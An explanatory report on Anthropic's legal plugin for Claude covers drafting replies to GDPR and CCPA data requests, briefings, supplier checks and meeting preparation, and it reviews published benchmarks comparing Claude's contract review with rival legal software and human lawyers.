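A California resident staying in Berlin for a few months might be able to rely on both laws. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* explains that residents keep their rights while temporarily outside the state, and the GDPR protects people in the EU. The retailer can meet both deadlines if it answers by 10 April.

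The lawyer types `/legal-response dsr` and pastes in the email. Claude finds the template and detects no trigger. It then asks for the customer's name and contact details, what the customer wants, what data is involved, which law applies and when the answer is due. For the EU customer, the first reply could read:

> **Subject:** Your deletion request, reference 2026-031
>
> Thank you for your email of 10 March 2026 asking us to delete your personal data under the GDPR. To confirm your identity, please reply from the email address on your customer account. We will answer in full by 10 April 2026. If you are unhappy with how we handle your request, you can complain to your data-protection authority.

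For the California customer, the lawyer would change the law cited, the date and the last sentence. The rest would work for California too, where the confirmation has to describe the identity check and tell the person when to expect an answer.

The retailer promises in the reply to act, but someone still has to delete the customer's data from its systems and tell service providers to do the same, including the stock-control supplier if it holds delivery addresses. California allows a company to leave data in backups until it next restores or uses them. The lawyer then runs the command again for the final reply, which in California must state whether the retailer has complied and that it will keep a record of the request.

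### A 30-day deadline that can be late

The instructions for drafting a reply contain no legal deadlines. Anthropic put those in a separate privacy law skill, the *Compliance Skill*, which it released with the original plugin. The skill's California deadlines match the official ones, but for the GDPR it lists 30 days instead of the law's one month, and a 60-day extension instead of two months.

For the request of 10 March, counting 30 days gives 9 April, one day earlier than necessary. In February, the same mistake makes the company late. The reply to a request that arrived on 10 February 2026 was due on 10 March, but counting 30 days gives 12 March.

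A reply that is two days late may matter to the person who asked. A year after the GDPR took effect, an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described many people accusing companies of missing the deadline, sometimes by only a day or two, and threatening to report them to regulators. A legal team can correct the skill file in a minute by replacing "30 days" with "one month" and "+60 days" with "two further months". The later version of the skill has the same error, so a team that updates the plugin should check the file again.

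### The same request from a former employee

Suppose the email of 10 March comes from a former warehouse manager who has threatened to sue the retailer over their dismissal. The retailer has told staff to keep the manager's file and related emails. At least three triggers apply: potential litigation, a former employee in a dispute, and data under a litigation hold. If the file includes sick notes, health data is a fourth trigger.

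Claude should stop and tell the user that this request isn't suitable for a template because deleting the file could destroy evidence. It should refer the user to the lawyer handling the dispute, and can also prepare a marked draft for that lawyer.

The stop doesn't extend the deadline. The retailer still has to answer by 10 April under the GDPR or 24 April in California. An exemption for employment data in California expired at the end of 2022, according to the Attorney General's page. Claude should mention the date, because Anthropic requires it to note the deadline on all regulated replies.

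The lawyer will probably refuse part of the request. Article 17 of the GDPR, as reproduced by the German firm DATUREX, exempts data that a company needs for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims" from the right to deletion. The privacy skill also has a rule against deleting data under a litigation hold. But the retailer may hold data unrelated to the dispute, such as the manager's subscription to a customer newsletter. Under the CPPA regulations, a company that refuses in part must explain its reasons in detail, delete everything the exception doesn't cover, and use what it keeps only for the purpose that justifies keeping it.

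All of this depends on Claude having information about the dispute. The former manager may write only "please delete my data" and sign with a name, and a junior colleague who handles the email may never have heard of the threatened lawsuit. Claude checks the triggers in step 3, before it asks for the requester's name in step 4, and none of its standard questions is about employment or disputes. The instructions also don't include a search of the team's email for the person's name. Claude could therefore report that it found no triggers because nobody had mentioned one.

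A team can fix this by adding two steps to the skill file. Claude should first ask whether the requester has ever worked for the company, is in a dispute with it, or is named in a litigation hold. It should then repeat the trigger check with those facts.

### Other compliance work

The compliance skill covers the steps in handling a personal-data request other than drafting the reply. Claude identifies which of eight types of request the person is making, such as access, correction or deletion, and which laws apply. It advises on verifying the person's identity without demanding excessive documents, and prepares a log entry with the date, the deadline and the colleague responsible. Before the company fulfils the request, Claude checks for exemptions, including legal claims, mandatory retention periods and the rights of other people. The company then collects the data from all its systems,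 replies, and keeps a record of what it did.

The skill also has a long checklist for data processing agreements. For the retailer's software supplier, Claude would check, among other things, where the supplier stores customers' addresses, which subcontractors can see them, whether the retailer can carry out audits and when the supplier must delete the data after the contract ends. The sample playbook allows the supplier 72 hours to report a security breach, but the checklist recommends 24 to 48 hours because the retailer has its own 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator. To avoid conflicting results, a team should choose one figure and use it in both files.

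The rest of the original skill covers keeping up with new laws and regulators' decisions. It includes advice on when to inform senior management, for example when a new rule affects the company's main business or a regulator opens an inquiry into the company.

Anthropic later turned the skill into a shortcut, described in *compliance-check*. The user describes a plan in a sentence, such as launching a referral program with cash rewards or moving EU customers' data to a US data center. Claude answers with one of three verdicts: proceed, proceed with conditions, or get further review. Below the verdict, it lists the laws that apply, which requirements the company has met, the risks, and the people who need to approve the plan. Product counsel could use this to check a new feature. Most of the file still covers privacy, though, so a question about advertising would get much less detailed guidance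 than one about personal data.

### Morning, research and incident briefings

Anthropic's *brief* command can help a lawyer identify which messages matter before replying. It has three modes, which the user selects by typing `daily`, `topic` or `incident` after the command.

For the daily briefing, Claude goes through the programs the team has connected. It checks email for new contract requests, replies from the other side in negotiations, and messages from outside lawyers. It checks the calendar for meetings that need preparation and deadlines due that week. It also reads overnight chat messages and, where possible, checks contract management software and the sales team's customer database. The briefing starts with urgent items, and every item should have a next step or a reason for being included.

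If the retailer's lawyer put the deletion request in the calendar when drafting the first reply, the briefing for Tuesday 7 April should show that the answer is due on Friday. Otherwise, Claude might find the deadline only if it appeared in an email or chat message.

The daily briefing can flag contract renewals too late. Claude lists contracts that expire in the next 30 days, but many renew automatically unless the customer gives notice earlier. Suppose the retailer's software contract ends on 30 June and requires 60 days' notice. The retailer has to cancel by 1 May, but the contract won't appear on the list until 31 May. A team can avoid this by extending the 30-day period in the file or putting the notice dates in its calendar.

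For a topic briefing, Claude answers a question from the company's own records. If the lawyer asks whether the retailer has ever agreed to pay a supplier's legal costs, Claude searches earlier contracts, memos, emails and chats, then summarizes the company's position and past decisions and notes what it couldn't find. It can't reliably say whether such a promise is enforceable in Texas. For questions about current law, Claude should recommend a legal research service such as Westlaw or Lexis, or an outside lawyer.

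The incident briefing is for emergencies. Suppose the software supplier emails at 9 a.m. on Monday to report that someone has stolen customers' addresses. Claude searches for messages about the theft, the supplier's contract, the retailer's insurance policies and its emergency plan. It then writes a timeline, lists the agreements involved and the people to contact, and ranks the actions to take by urgency. If the GDPR applies, Claude should flag the 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator, which would be 9 a.m. on Thursday. It should also point out any duty to preserve documents and recommend outside counsel if the matter is significant.

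Anthropic tells Claude to work quickly with the information available and list the gaps. The first version may therefore be wrong about, for example, how many customers the theft affects, so the lawyer should run the command again as reports come in.

### Looking up a supplier

When the retailer's purchasing department wants to place a new order, someone has to find out which agreements are already in place. With `/vendor-check`, Claude does this in six steps, according to Anthropic's *vendor-check*:

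1. Identify the supplier, allowing for trade names, abbreviations and parent companies.
2. Search the connected programs, starting with contract management software.
3. List each agreement with its status, dates, renewal terms, main clauses and amendments.
4. Look for missing agreements.
5. Write a report that also shows where the signed copies are.
6. Explain which programs it couldn't search.

Step 4 is the most useful for a lawyer. If Claude finds the main contract and an NDA with the software supplier but no data processing agreement, it should flag the missing agreement, because the supplier holds customers' addresses. Claude also highlights agreements that expire within 90 days. The contract that ends on 30 June would be highlighted from 1 April, a month before the last day to give notice, but only if someone runs the command.

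Anthropic limits how far back Claude looks in some programs. In contract management software, it searches for agreements that expired in the last three years. Anthropic's NDA rules treat a confidentiality duty of up to five years after the term as normal, so an NDA that ended four years ago may still bind the retailer and be missing from those results. The search of stored documents has no time limit, so Claude could still find the NDA there. In email, Claude looks at only the last six months, so it would probably miss a price change that a colleague agreed to by email eight months ago. A team with long supplier relationships should raise both limits.

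### Preparing for meetings and following up

The original plugin also has a skill for meetings that involve legal matters. In the February version of Anthropic's *Meeting Briefing Skill*, Claude identifies the meeting and the user's role in it, decides what preparation the meeting needs, collects material from the connected programs, writes a briefing, and lists what it couldn't find or confirm.

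How Claude prepares depends on the type of meeting. For a board meeting, it gathers the main legal risks and lawsuits, and the decisions the board has to make. For a meeting with a regulator, it adds earlier correspondence and notes what the company's lawyers can't discuss without risking legal privilege, the protection for confidential legal advice.

Suppose the retailer has a call with its software supplier about the $30,000 liability cap. The briefing would list who will attend and what each of them wants, the state of the draft contract, points to make, questions to ask, and the terms the retailer can't give up. It should also include any unkept promises from the last call. The lawyer can read this shortly before the call instead of searching through three months of emails.

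After the meeting, Claude helps turn the notes into tasks. Each task should be specific and have one owner and an exact date, such as "Priya sends the supplier new wording for section 8.2 by 17 April" rather than "Follow up on the contract". Anthropic recommends checking urgent tasks daily and ordinary ones weekly, and telling the owner's manager when a task is overdue. In the first version, someone had to remember to ask Claude for these checks, but the later scheduled tasks in Cowork can run them automatically.

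### Email, calendars and filing

What Claude can do with a finished draft depends on which programs are connected and how they are set up. The reply skill has Claude offer to save the reply as a draft email and add the deadline to the user's calendar. The meeting skill adds offers to send out the task list, file the notes and update the company's records. Before the Microsoft 365 connector gained its writing tools in July, a lawyer who used Outlook had to copy the reply into an email and enter 10 April in the calendar by hand. Box users can also have Claude save documents, because the Box connector Anthropic described in May can create and update files.

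When a program isn't connected, Claude may suggest a specific way to check by hand. In a supplier check without email, for example, it suggests searching the inbox for the supplier's name together with "agreement" or "NDA". The daily and incident briefings end with a list of missing sources. If nothing is connected, a daily briefing has no content, but Claude can still draft a reply if the user pastes in the inquiry and supplies the facts.

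Before May, the lawyer generally had to notice an important email and start the right command, or wait for the next morning's briefing. The Outlook add-in, announced on 12 May, puts Claude in the inbox, where it flags contract requests, drafts replies and cover notes, and schedules follow-ups. The connector lets Claude search Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's document storage from Cowork. A team can use both once it has decided which mailboxes Claude may read, since some contain confidential legal advice.

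Anthropic says the new practice-area plugins also run in the add-ins. Two of them handle the most sensitive replies. The privacy plugin drafts answers to personal-data requests with the legal deadline, and the litigation plugin manages legal holds and sorts incoming subpoenas. A team that installs both would need `legal-response` mainly for replying to suppliers, NDA requests and insurers.

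## What do tests and users show about how well it works?

Published tests suggest that Claude can do a useful first review of a contract but often misses points in the company's playbook, especially when the contract is long. Most of the testers sell or develop competing software, and most tested Claude without the plugin's instructions. None of the tests described here covered supplier checks or morning briefings. Nearly all the figures on time saved come from Anthropic.

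### Three tests by a competitor

The Contract Network sells AI software for negotiating clinical research agreements. On 9 February 2026, ten days after Anthropic released the plugin, the company published the results of running both products on the same contracts. Wagner (2026), in *Before the market declared SaaS dead*, gives these numbers of substantive changes:

| Contract | Claude's instructions | Claude's changes | The Contract Network's changes |
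|---|---|---|---|
| NDA for the sale of a company | Anthropic's NDA skill | About 6 | More than 50 |
| The same NDA | The Contract Network's playbook | About 30 | About 45 |
| Clinical trial agreement | The Contract Network's playbook | 11 | 163 |

In the first test, Claude left eight of the NDA's fifteen sections unchanged. It mostly added comments explaining problems and suggesting how to negotiate, which suits a skill meant mainly for sorting NDAs. This NDA banned the buyer from recruiting the other company's staff for three years. That makes it red under Anthropic's original rules, so a lawyer would have had to review it however many edits Claude proposed.

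Wagner accepted that the first comparison was uneven, because The Contract Network's software had a detailed playbook and Claude had only general guidance. With the same playbook, Claude made about five times as many changes and covered most of the buyer's main protections. It still missed several protections that the playbook called for, including a restriction on transferring the agreement to someone else. Claude also tended to add new sections at the end, while the other software edited existing sentences. Wagner argues that the other side's lawyers can more easily reject a separate section as a new demand.

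The third contract, a clinical trial agreement, was longer and more technical. Such agreements set the terms on which a hospital or research center runs a study for a sponsor, such as a drug company. The Contract Network's edits were stronger in 22 of the 30 sections. Claude's were stronger in one, where it caught a license problem that the other software missed. The remaining seven were about equal or mixed. Most of Claude's 11 changes were small, such as replacing "immediately" with "promptly" or raising an insurance figure.

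Claude failed to correct a clause in the draft that let the sponsor delay publication of the research for up to 90 days, with 30 to review the paper and 60 more to protect possible patents. The playbook called for a longer review but no second delay. The Contract Network's software set a single limit of 45 days.

The Contract Network had a stake in the result, as Wagner acknowledges. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted every section-by-section grade, and the company then reviewed and agreed with them. The three tests used only two contracts, neither typical of a retailer's everyday work.

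A count of edits doesn't measure quality either. In the NDA's section on carve-outs, for instance, most of The Contract Network's changes inserted "or your Representatives". That helps a buyer whose advisers will handle the information, but it is one improvement made several times. The clauses Claude left unedited are better evidence than the totals. The playbook gave a clear position on publication delays and on the sponsor's use of patients' health information, but Claude changed neither clause.

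### Claude for Word, a rival tool and a lawyer

Ivo, which also sells contract review software, compared its product with Claude for Word and a human lawyer in April 2026. All three reviewed the same 19 real contracts, including NDAs, service agreements and data processing agreements. The lawyer was a special counsel with eight years' experience at a large US firm. According to Ivo's *Contract Review Comparison*, attorneys who didn't know who had produced each review gave these average scores out of 10:

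| Reviewer | Score | Average time per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Human lawyer | 4.56 | About 32 minutes |
| Ivo | 4.52 | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| Claude for Word, with Opus 4.6 | 3.50 | 4 minutes 53 seconds |

Ivo calls the study independent, but according to the report, Ivo conducted it. The report also gives the number of judges as three in its description of the method and five in its FAQ. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* has the same discrepancy. Three is more likely, because Ivo's press release gives that number throughout. Someone may have confused the number of judges with the number of scoring criteria, which was five.

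Artificial Lawyer said that none of the scores looked amazing. An experienced lawyer earned less than half the available points, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the three reviewers. Claude came closest to the others at spotting issues. It did worst at making small, precise edits and at choosing among several acceptable positions.

Ivo tested the Claude for Word add-in and supplied a playbook as part of the user's request. In one NDA, Claude correctly deleted a promise to indemnify the other side but left out the standard comment that the playbook required with the deletion. The legal plugin might have prevented this mistake, because its review instructions require a rationale for every proposed change, but Ivo's test doesn't show how well those instructions work.

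The times are among the few outside figures on speed. Claude finished a review about 27 minutes sooner than the lawyer, but a legal team would save less than that because someone still has to check Claude's work. If checking takes 15 minutes, the team saves about 12.

### One company's rules and its own NDAs

The test closest to everyday in-house work comes from *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), a paper from Fujitsu Research India. It used 95 guidelines from a company's NDA playbook and five real NDAs. The company's legal team had verified whether each NDA complied with each guideline, giving 475 correct answers. The paper compares asking a model directly with the researchers' own method, also called PolicyGuard. That method is research rather than a product on sale, but the researchers still had a stake in the result.

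To test Claude Cowork, the researchers chose 40 guidelines at random and left out one NDA that they couldn't share with an outside system. They put the guidelines in a `legal.local.md` file, the playbook file that the plugin uses, and asked Claude for a separate answer on each guideline. Their description of the setup doesn't mention the plugin, so the test may have measured Cowork with a playbook but without Anthropic's legal skills.

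Claude Opus 4.6 got 85% of 160 decisions right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 76%. Opus made 24 mistakes, an average of six per NDA.

The 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the correct answers in the test were "compliant". Always giving that answer would have been right in 86.5% of the full set of 475 decisions, according to the paper's results table, although elsewhere the paper gives the share of compliant answers as roughly 70%. The researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which ignores correctly approved clauses and penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 out of 100.

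The individual scores imply that, across the four NDAs, Opus correctly identified 27 problems and made 24 mistakes, each either a missed problem or a false alarm. If the retailer had 40 positions on NDAs and got similar results, its lawyer would have to find about six wrong answers in each report, with no indication of which they were.

PolicyGuard itself scored 70.8 with Sonnet 4.5, an older Claude model. That was higher than the score for Opus 4.6 in Cowork, but not by much. The researchers also found that longer contracts and sets of guidelines sometimes reached Cowork's session limits, so a team with a long playbook may have to run it in parts.

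### Does reading everything at once cause the mistakes?

Wagner attributes Claude's missed edits to the way the plugin reviews contracts. Claude reads the whole contract and playbook, then produces all its findings in a single pass. In a clinical trial agreement, it has to compare some thirty sections with more than fifty positions, and it overlooks some of them. The Contract Network's software instead takes one playbook position at a time, finds the relevant clauses and sends only those to an AI model. It does this for every position, so it can't skip one.

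The results fit this explanation. With the same playbook, Claude made about two-thirds as many changes as the other software on the NDA, but only 7% as many on the longer clinical trial agreement. However, the clinical trial agreement also required knowledge of medical privacy and research rules, so the subject may account for part of the gap.

LegalOn, another seller of contract review software, makes the same argument with much more data. Its paper, *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), reports 3,282 comparisons between LegalOn's software and leading general AI models. The software checked each contract against about 21 guidelines separately, while the general models received the contract and all the guidelines at once. An AI judge then chose the better review without knowing which system had written it.

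LegalOn finished 87 Elo points ahead of its nearest competitor, Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning about 62 of every 100 comparisons. LegalOn's product checks one guideline at a time and also has legal training that the general models lack, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of the two. LegalOn also didn't let Claude divide the work itself.

LegalOn found that general models often approved a clause that met only one of two required conditions. They also confirmed that a clause existed without checking the number in it, or failed to notice that a required statement was missing. Anthropic's sample playbook has a position that combines two conditions, a data processing agreement and notice of a breach within 72 hours. The retailer could write these as separate positions so that Claude has to check each one.

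The PolicyGuard results suggest that dividing the work isn't enough to prevent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 made 24 even though it had to give an answer on every guideline. In another part of the study, Malik and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the full NDA and one guideline at a time. It got 76% of the answers right and flagged many clauses that complied. Giving it only the most relevant paragraphs didn't noticeably improve the results.

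When the researchers added a precise version of each guideline to the original text, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. A precise guideline states exactly which wording breaks it. For example, the retailer could replace "the confidentiality period should be reasonable" with "flag any confidentiality period longer than five years, unless it covers only trade secrets".

A Japanese test is further evidence that document length isn't the only difficulty. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a business scenario and a single contract clause, then asked for the risks, points to negotiate and a revised clause. The clauses came from Japanese government model contracts, whose official commentary supplied three to six points that a good answer should mention.

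Opus 5.5 covered just under half of the points (0.478), although it had only one clause to consider. Some of its omissions may have been sensible, because the score measures agreement with one official commentary, which concentrates on startups' concerns. The model also wrote the checklists from the commentary and graded the answers, which may have raised its score. Shin's company, X-Law, offers its own legal AI service.

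Claude had no company playbook in the test, so it had to work out for itself many concerns that a playbook would have listed. The result is therefore most relevant to a retailer whose playbook doesn't mention a clause, and less so where the company has a written position. Opus did far better at drafting, scoring 0.978 when it wrote six entire contracts from lists of agreed terms.

Wagner also considers the obvious objection to the single-pass argument, that an AI agent can divide the work. Cowork is such an agent. Anthropic's guide for legal organizations describes subagents, which each do one limited job, such as extracting a clause or checking defined terms, and report back to Claude. Each has its own working memory, so a long matter is less likely to overload any of them. The original plugin's list of fourteen files includes no subagents, but a company could add them.

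Wagner answers that an agent still needs to know how to divide the work and how a change in one document affects the others. That takes legal and technical expertise, built up over thousands of contracts. This is a fair point for clinical trials, where the contract has to agree with the study plan, the budget and the patients' consent form. It is less persuasive for the retailer's software contract, which is simpler.

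A legal team can deal with skipped positions simply by telling Claude to return one line for every position in the playbook, even when no change is needed, quoting the relevant clause or stating that there is none. The Fujitsu researchers did much the same. The lawyer can then see whether Claude considered each position, although this doesn't guarantee that Claude judged it correctly.

Dividing the work can also reduce accuracy. An AI model that sees only the liability clause will miss an appendix that excludes indemnities from the cap. Shin saw a similar effect when a smaller model answered Japanese bar exam questions. Judging each statement in a question separately lowered its score by 3 to 14 points out of 175, compared with considering the question as a whole. The better method is probably to read everything, check each position separately, and then look for clauses that affect one another.

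### Results with newer models

Wagner, Ivo and LegalOn tested Claude with models that Anthropic has since replaced. Newer models may do better with the same instructions, since Opus 4.6 made 15 fewer mistakes than Sonnet 4.6 on the Fujitsu researchers' NDAs. But later tests used different contracts and scoring methods, so their results don't show how much Claude has improved since February.

RedlineBench, which micro1 developed with the company Crosby, is the later test most like the plugin's contract review. It simulates three negotiations over software contracts, each with four rounds of edits. The AI model received the contract, a playbook for its side and a skill file explaining how to edit the document. Attorneys wrote the scoring criteria, and a panel of three AI judges applied them.

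Claude Fable 5 scored 47.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 50.5%. Fable 5's score comes from a single run, and the other models' scores are averages of three runs.

All the models did worst in the opening round, when they had to decide what to change in a new template. Fable 5 scored 22.6% in that round and Opus 4.8 scored 17.9%, compared with 50% to 59% in later rounds. A team would normally run `/review-contract` in the opening round. The plugin's list of twelve clause types and its three negotiation priorities might help Claude choose what to change, but RedlineBench didn't test them.

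The models were also weak at rejecting the other side's changes once negotiations were under way. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting a change, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. If the retailer raises the liability cap to twelve months' fees and the supplier changes it back to three, Claude may accept the change when it should push back. The lawyer should check the playbook before agreeing to any change that Claude proposes to accept.

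RedlineBench also gives some support to Wagner's point about the number of edits. Attorneys made an average of 29.5 edits per task, while Opus 4.8 made 10.8 and Fable 5 made 21.6. The attorneys' edits were also much shorter, averaging about 100 characters, compared with 464 for Opus and 318 for Fable. A low count can be a sign of missed issues, but making more edits doesn't ensure that they are right. GPT-5.5 made 27 per task, almost as many as the attorneys, but earned only half the available points.

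For work other than redlining, there is a test by GC AI, a company that sells an AI assistant for in-house lawyers. In GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench*, an AI judge scored answers to 100 tasks against criteria written by the company's attorneys. Claude Opus 4.7 met 68.4% of the criteria, compared with 79.8% for ChatGPT and 86.8% for GC AI's own product. Claude's results varied considerably by type of work:

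| Type of task | Criteria met by Claude |
|---|---|
| Comparing documents or practices | 81.4% |
| Drafting | 74.9% |
| Assessing risks | 71.1% |
| Analyzing contracts | 66.3% |
| Extracting information | 57.0% |

The low score for extracting information matters for supplier checks and contract lists, which depend on finding the right dates and terms. Each task was a single request, with source documents where needed. A company using the plugin would also give Claude a playbook or templates, and could correct a poor answer in a second message. ChatGPT is also a general tool, so its result shows that the lack of specialist legal software doesn't fully explain Claude's disadvantage in this test.

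Tests of whole legal assignments have much stricter pass marks. Harvey, a legal AI company, created a benchmark in which an AI agent uses a set of files to produce legal documents. The agent completes a task only if its work meets every criterion. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, reported results from its own version of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the individual criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks.

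Those two figures are compatible because a single mistake fails the whole task. If a model had an independent 93.6% chance of meeting each of a task's 30 criteria, it would meet all 30 only about 14% of the time. Similarly, a contract review with 29 correct findings may save the lawyer time, but its one incorrect finding could be about an important term such as the liability cap.

The most recent results, from 19 November, are in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 of Harvey's non-public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 9.2% of them, the equivalent of 11 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5%, or six. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.1%. Vals AI says its results aren't comparable with those from Artificial Analysis, so the lower percentages don't show that Claude has got worse since July.

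Many of Harvey's tasks involve company takeovers, lawsuits or share offerings, which are harder than sorting a supplier's NDA. Vals AI also ran the models with general document-handling skills, not Anthropic's legal skills. Still, the results show that even current models rarely finish a complex legal assignment without a mistake, and that a team shouldn't assume Claude is the best model for this kind of work.

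### How Anthropic's own lawyers use Claude

Anthropic's guide describes four ways its legal team uses Claude. The figures are the company's own, and the guide doesn't give the number of documents behind them:

| Work | What Claude does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing review | Checks a draft for problems such as exaggerated claims and suggests fixes before a lawyer sees it | Turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours |
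| Employees' outside activities | Compares a request, such as joining a nonprofit's board, with company policy and recommends a decision | No time given |
| Privacy assessments | Drafts a new assessment using earlier ones and a skill listing common concerns | About two hours fell to 30 minutes each |
| Contract redlining | Compares versions and suggests wording from the company's playbook | "Hours to minutes" per agreement |

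The marketing figure measures how long employees wait for an answer, not how long lawyers spend on it. Anthropic's lawyers still read every blog post, after Claude has removed the obvious problems. In the privacy example, the time saved is working time. A team that writes four assessments a month would save about six hours if it got the same result.

Other changes at Anthropic, such as hiring, could also have shortened these times. Legal Business reported in August that the legal department had grown from five people in 2023 to nearly 100. The guide doesn't compare similar requests handled with and without Claude over the same period, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the tool.

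These systems also differ from the plugin that other companies can install. Marketing staff use a shared Claude project with a skill based on the lawyers' past advice. Claude can read a folder of earlier assessments for privacy work, and it comments on contracts directly in Google Docs. The February plugin has no command for the first three jobs, although a company could build similar skills. Anthropic's lawyers also have colleagues who develop Claude, an advantage few three-person legal teams have.

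Another company can copy the choice of work. All four jobs follow a regular pattern, have earlier examples or written rules for Claude to use, and end with a lawyer's review. The retailer's marketing staff, for example, could ask Claude to check a claim such as "Britain's cheapest trainers" against the lawyers' past advice, and add the evidence for it before sending the advertisement to legal.

### Use outside Anthropic

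Anthropic told Bloomberg Government in May that 20,000 people had signed up for its webinar on Claude for legal work. This suggests that many lawyers are interested in Claude, but it is little evidence about the plugin itself. People may sign up for other reasons, such as following a competitor, and never install the plugin.

In its announcement of Claude for Legal, Anthropic also described legal professionals as "the most engaged Claude Cowork users of any knowledge-work function" since the first plugin's release. It didn't define "engaged" or give a number. The word could mean that lawyers use Cowork more often than accountants or marketers, or that they give it longer tasks, but neither would show that they get better results. Lawyers can also use Cowork without the plugin, so their engagement may not reflect use of the plugin.

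A 2026 report by FTI Consulting and the legal software company Relativity, which Anthropic cites in its guide, found that 87% of general counsel said their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. That figure covers all generative AI tools, including ChatGPT and specialist legal software, so it doesn't show how many departments use Anthropic's legal tool.

The customer comments on Anthropic's website are favorable, as expected, since the company chose them. Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* quotes one customer whose lawyers compared Claude Fable 5 with their existing model in a blind review and found that Fable's redlines "matched or beat our current model every time". This is more specific than most of the praise, but the quotation doesn't give the number of contracts or reviewers. Another customer, from the consultancy Accenture, mentions productivity gains without giving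 a figure.

Independent users have published opinions, such as the favorable verdict from the lawyers at Allens, more often than measurements. David Sparks, who practiced law for 30 years and uses AI for contract review, recommends it for first reviews, standard wording and comparing versions. But in *A (Retired) Lawyer's Take on Claude's Legal Plugin*, he expects AI to miss the unusual clause on page 12 that changes the entire deal, the kind lawyers learn to look for after one has caused them trouble. Despite the poor test results, Wagner praises how quickly Claude produces a first draft and how easily users can ask it follow-up questions.

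None of these users reports how many hours the plugin saved. Anthropic's guide recommends that legal teams run a trial and record how long a job takes before and after introducing Claude, and how often a lawyer keeps its draft without substantial rewriting. The retailer could do this with its next 20 supplier contracts, counting the time its lawyer spends checking Claude's work. If a review used to take 60 minutes and now takes 10 minutes to set up and 30 to check and correct, the saving is 20 minutes per contract, or nearly seven hours over the trial.

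## How do its abilities compare with those of existing legal software?

Legal departments already buy software for much of what the plugin does. Some products store and track contracts, and others review them inside Microsoft Word. General legal assistants handle research and drafting, and databases hold court decisions and statutes. In February 2026 the plugin was most similar to the review tools. It didn't store contracts or include case law, so it couldn't replace contract management software or a research database. Anthropic later connected Claude to products that do both, but companies usually have to pay for those separately.

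| Job | Existing products | What the February plugin did | What it lacked | What Anthropic added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing contracts | Ironclad, Agiloft | Looked up one supplier's agreements in connected programs | A shared store, recorded approvals, renewal tracking | Connectors to Ironclad and Docusign, renewal tracking |
| Reviewing contracts in Word | Ivo, LegalOn, Spellbook | Compared clauses with a playbook and suggested wording | Tracked changes in the contract itself | Claude for Word, a connector to Definely |
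| General legal assistance | Harvey, Legora | Wrote briefings, risk scores and routine replies | The specialists' depth and data controls | Practice-area plugins, a connector to Harvey |
| Legal research | Westlaw with CoCounsel, Lexis | Searched the company's own records | Court decisions and statutes | Connectors to CoCounsel Legal and several case-law collections |

### Managing contracts after signature

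*Ironclad pricing*, by the rival vendor ContractSafe, describes a typical buyer of contract management software. She manages a couple of thousand contracts and has no full-time administrator. Sales staff email her their requests, and finance wants a log of approvals and a warning before each notice period ends.

The February plugin does only a little of what contract management software does. With `/vendor-check`, Claude can find the agreements with one named supplier. If a retailer's finance director asks which of 2,000 contracts renew automatically next quarter, contract management software that has recorded the renewal dates can answer with a filter. Claude would have to find the contracts in several folders and read them one by one. Claude can also recommend an approval route, but nothing in the plugin stops a sales manager from signing without approval.

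The plugin was also a tool for one person at a time. Anthropic's 24 February marketplace let a company give every lawyer the same instructions, but it didn't pool their results. If two of the retailer's lawyers review contracts from the same supplier, neither sees the other's report unless someone saves it in a shared folder.

Jenn McCarron, former head of legal operations at Netflix and co-founder of Contracts.ai, told Bloomberg Government in the week after the release that Cowork makes individual employees more productive. But "It's not a platform", she said, because a platform connects more systems and stores information from more of a company's data. She was more impressed by the plugin's individual functions. Other companies already sold NDA triage, but few Fortune 500 legal departments were using it, and not every contract software company offered playbook comparison.

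In May, Anthropic connected Claude to other companies' contract-storage products. With the Ironclad connector, a lawyer can ask about the company's contracts in plain language and see only what their own Ironclad permissions allow. The Docusign connector finds terms such as renewal dates, and Anthropic says it can also run an agreement's workflow from drafting through to after signing. If the retailer has neither product, its contracts stay in their existing folders.

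### Reviewing contracts inside Word

Ivo, LegalOn and Spellbook sell contract review that works in Word, where most lawyers edit their contracts. Kozaris and colleagues, the lawyers at Allens who tested the February plugin, considered it a weakness that the plugin worked outside Word. In their experience, lawyers are much more likely to adopt a tool that works in Word and Outlook.

Claude for Word removed most of this difference. By May, Claude could also delete internal comments before a draft went to the other side and check the formatting of the signature copy. Deleting comments makes the retailer less likely to reveal to the supplier that it would settle for a $90,000 liability cap.

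Claude can connect to Definely, a contract drafting tool that can trace where a contract uses a defined term and how an edit affects the rest of the agreement. For example, if a contract caps liability at twelve months' "Fees" and the supplier changes the definition of "Fees" to exclude support charges, the cap falls even though nobody has edited the liability clause.

Specialists such as LegalOn still have their own methods of checking a contract. Products that offer less of their own were more exposed to competition from the plugin. Richard Tromans, who writes Artificial Lawyer, thought it could displace basic contract review companies. Most of those companies have no publicly traded shares, so if he is right, the companies hit by the February selloff were mostly not the ones most at risk.

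### General legal assistants

Harvey and Legora do a wider range of work than Anthropic's tool, including research, drafting and due diligence (examining a company's documents before a takeover). Harvey sells mainly to large organizations, and its customers include half of the 100 top-earning US law firms, according to Metronome, a billing software company. Legora began in the Stockholm office of the law firm Mannheimer Swartling, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world*, and runs on other companies' AI models.

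Kozaris and colleagues found some overlap between the plugin and these specialist products, but judged that the specialist products had deeper legal functions, were easier for lawyers to use and had stronger data controls. Specialist products can also use the best model for each task, whereas the plugin in Cowork uses only Anthropic's models. This could affect the quality of the work, because Claude hasn't always been the strongest model in legal tests.

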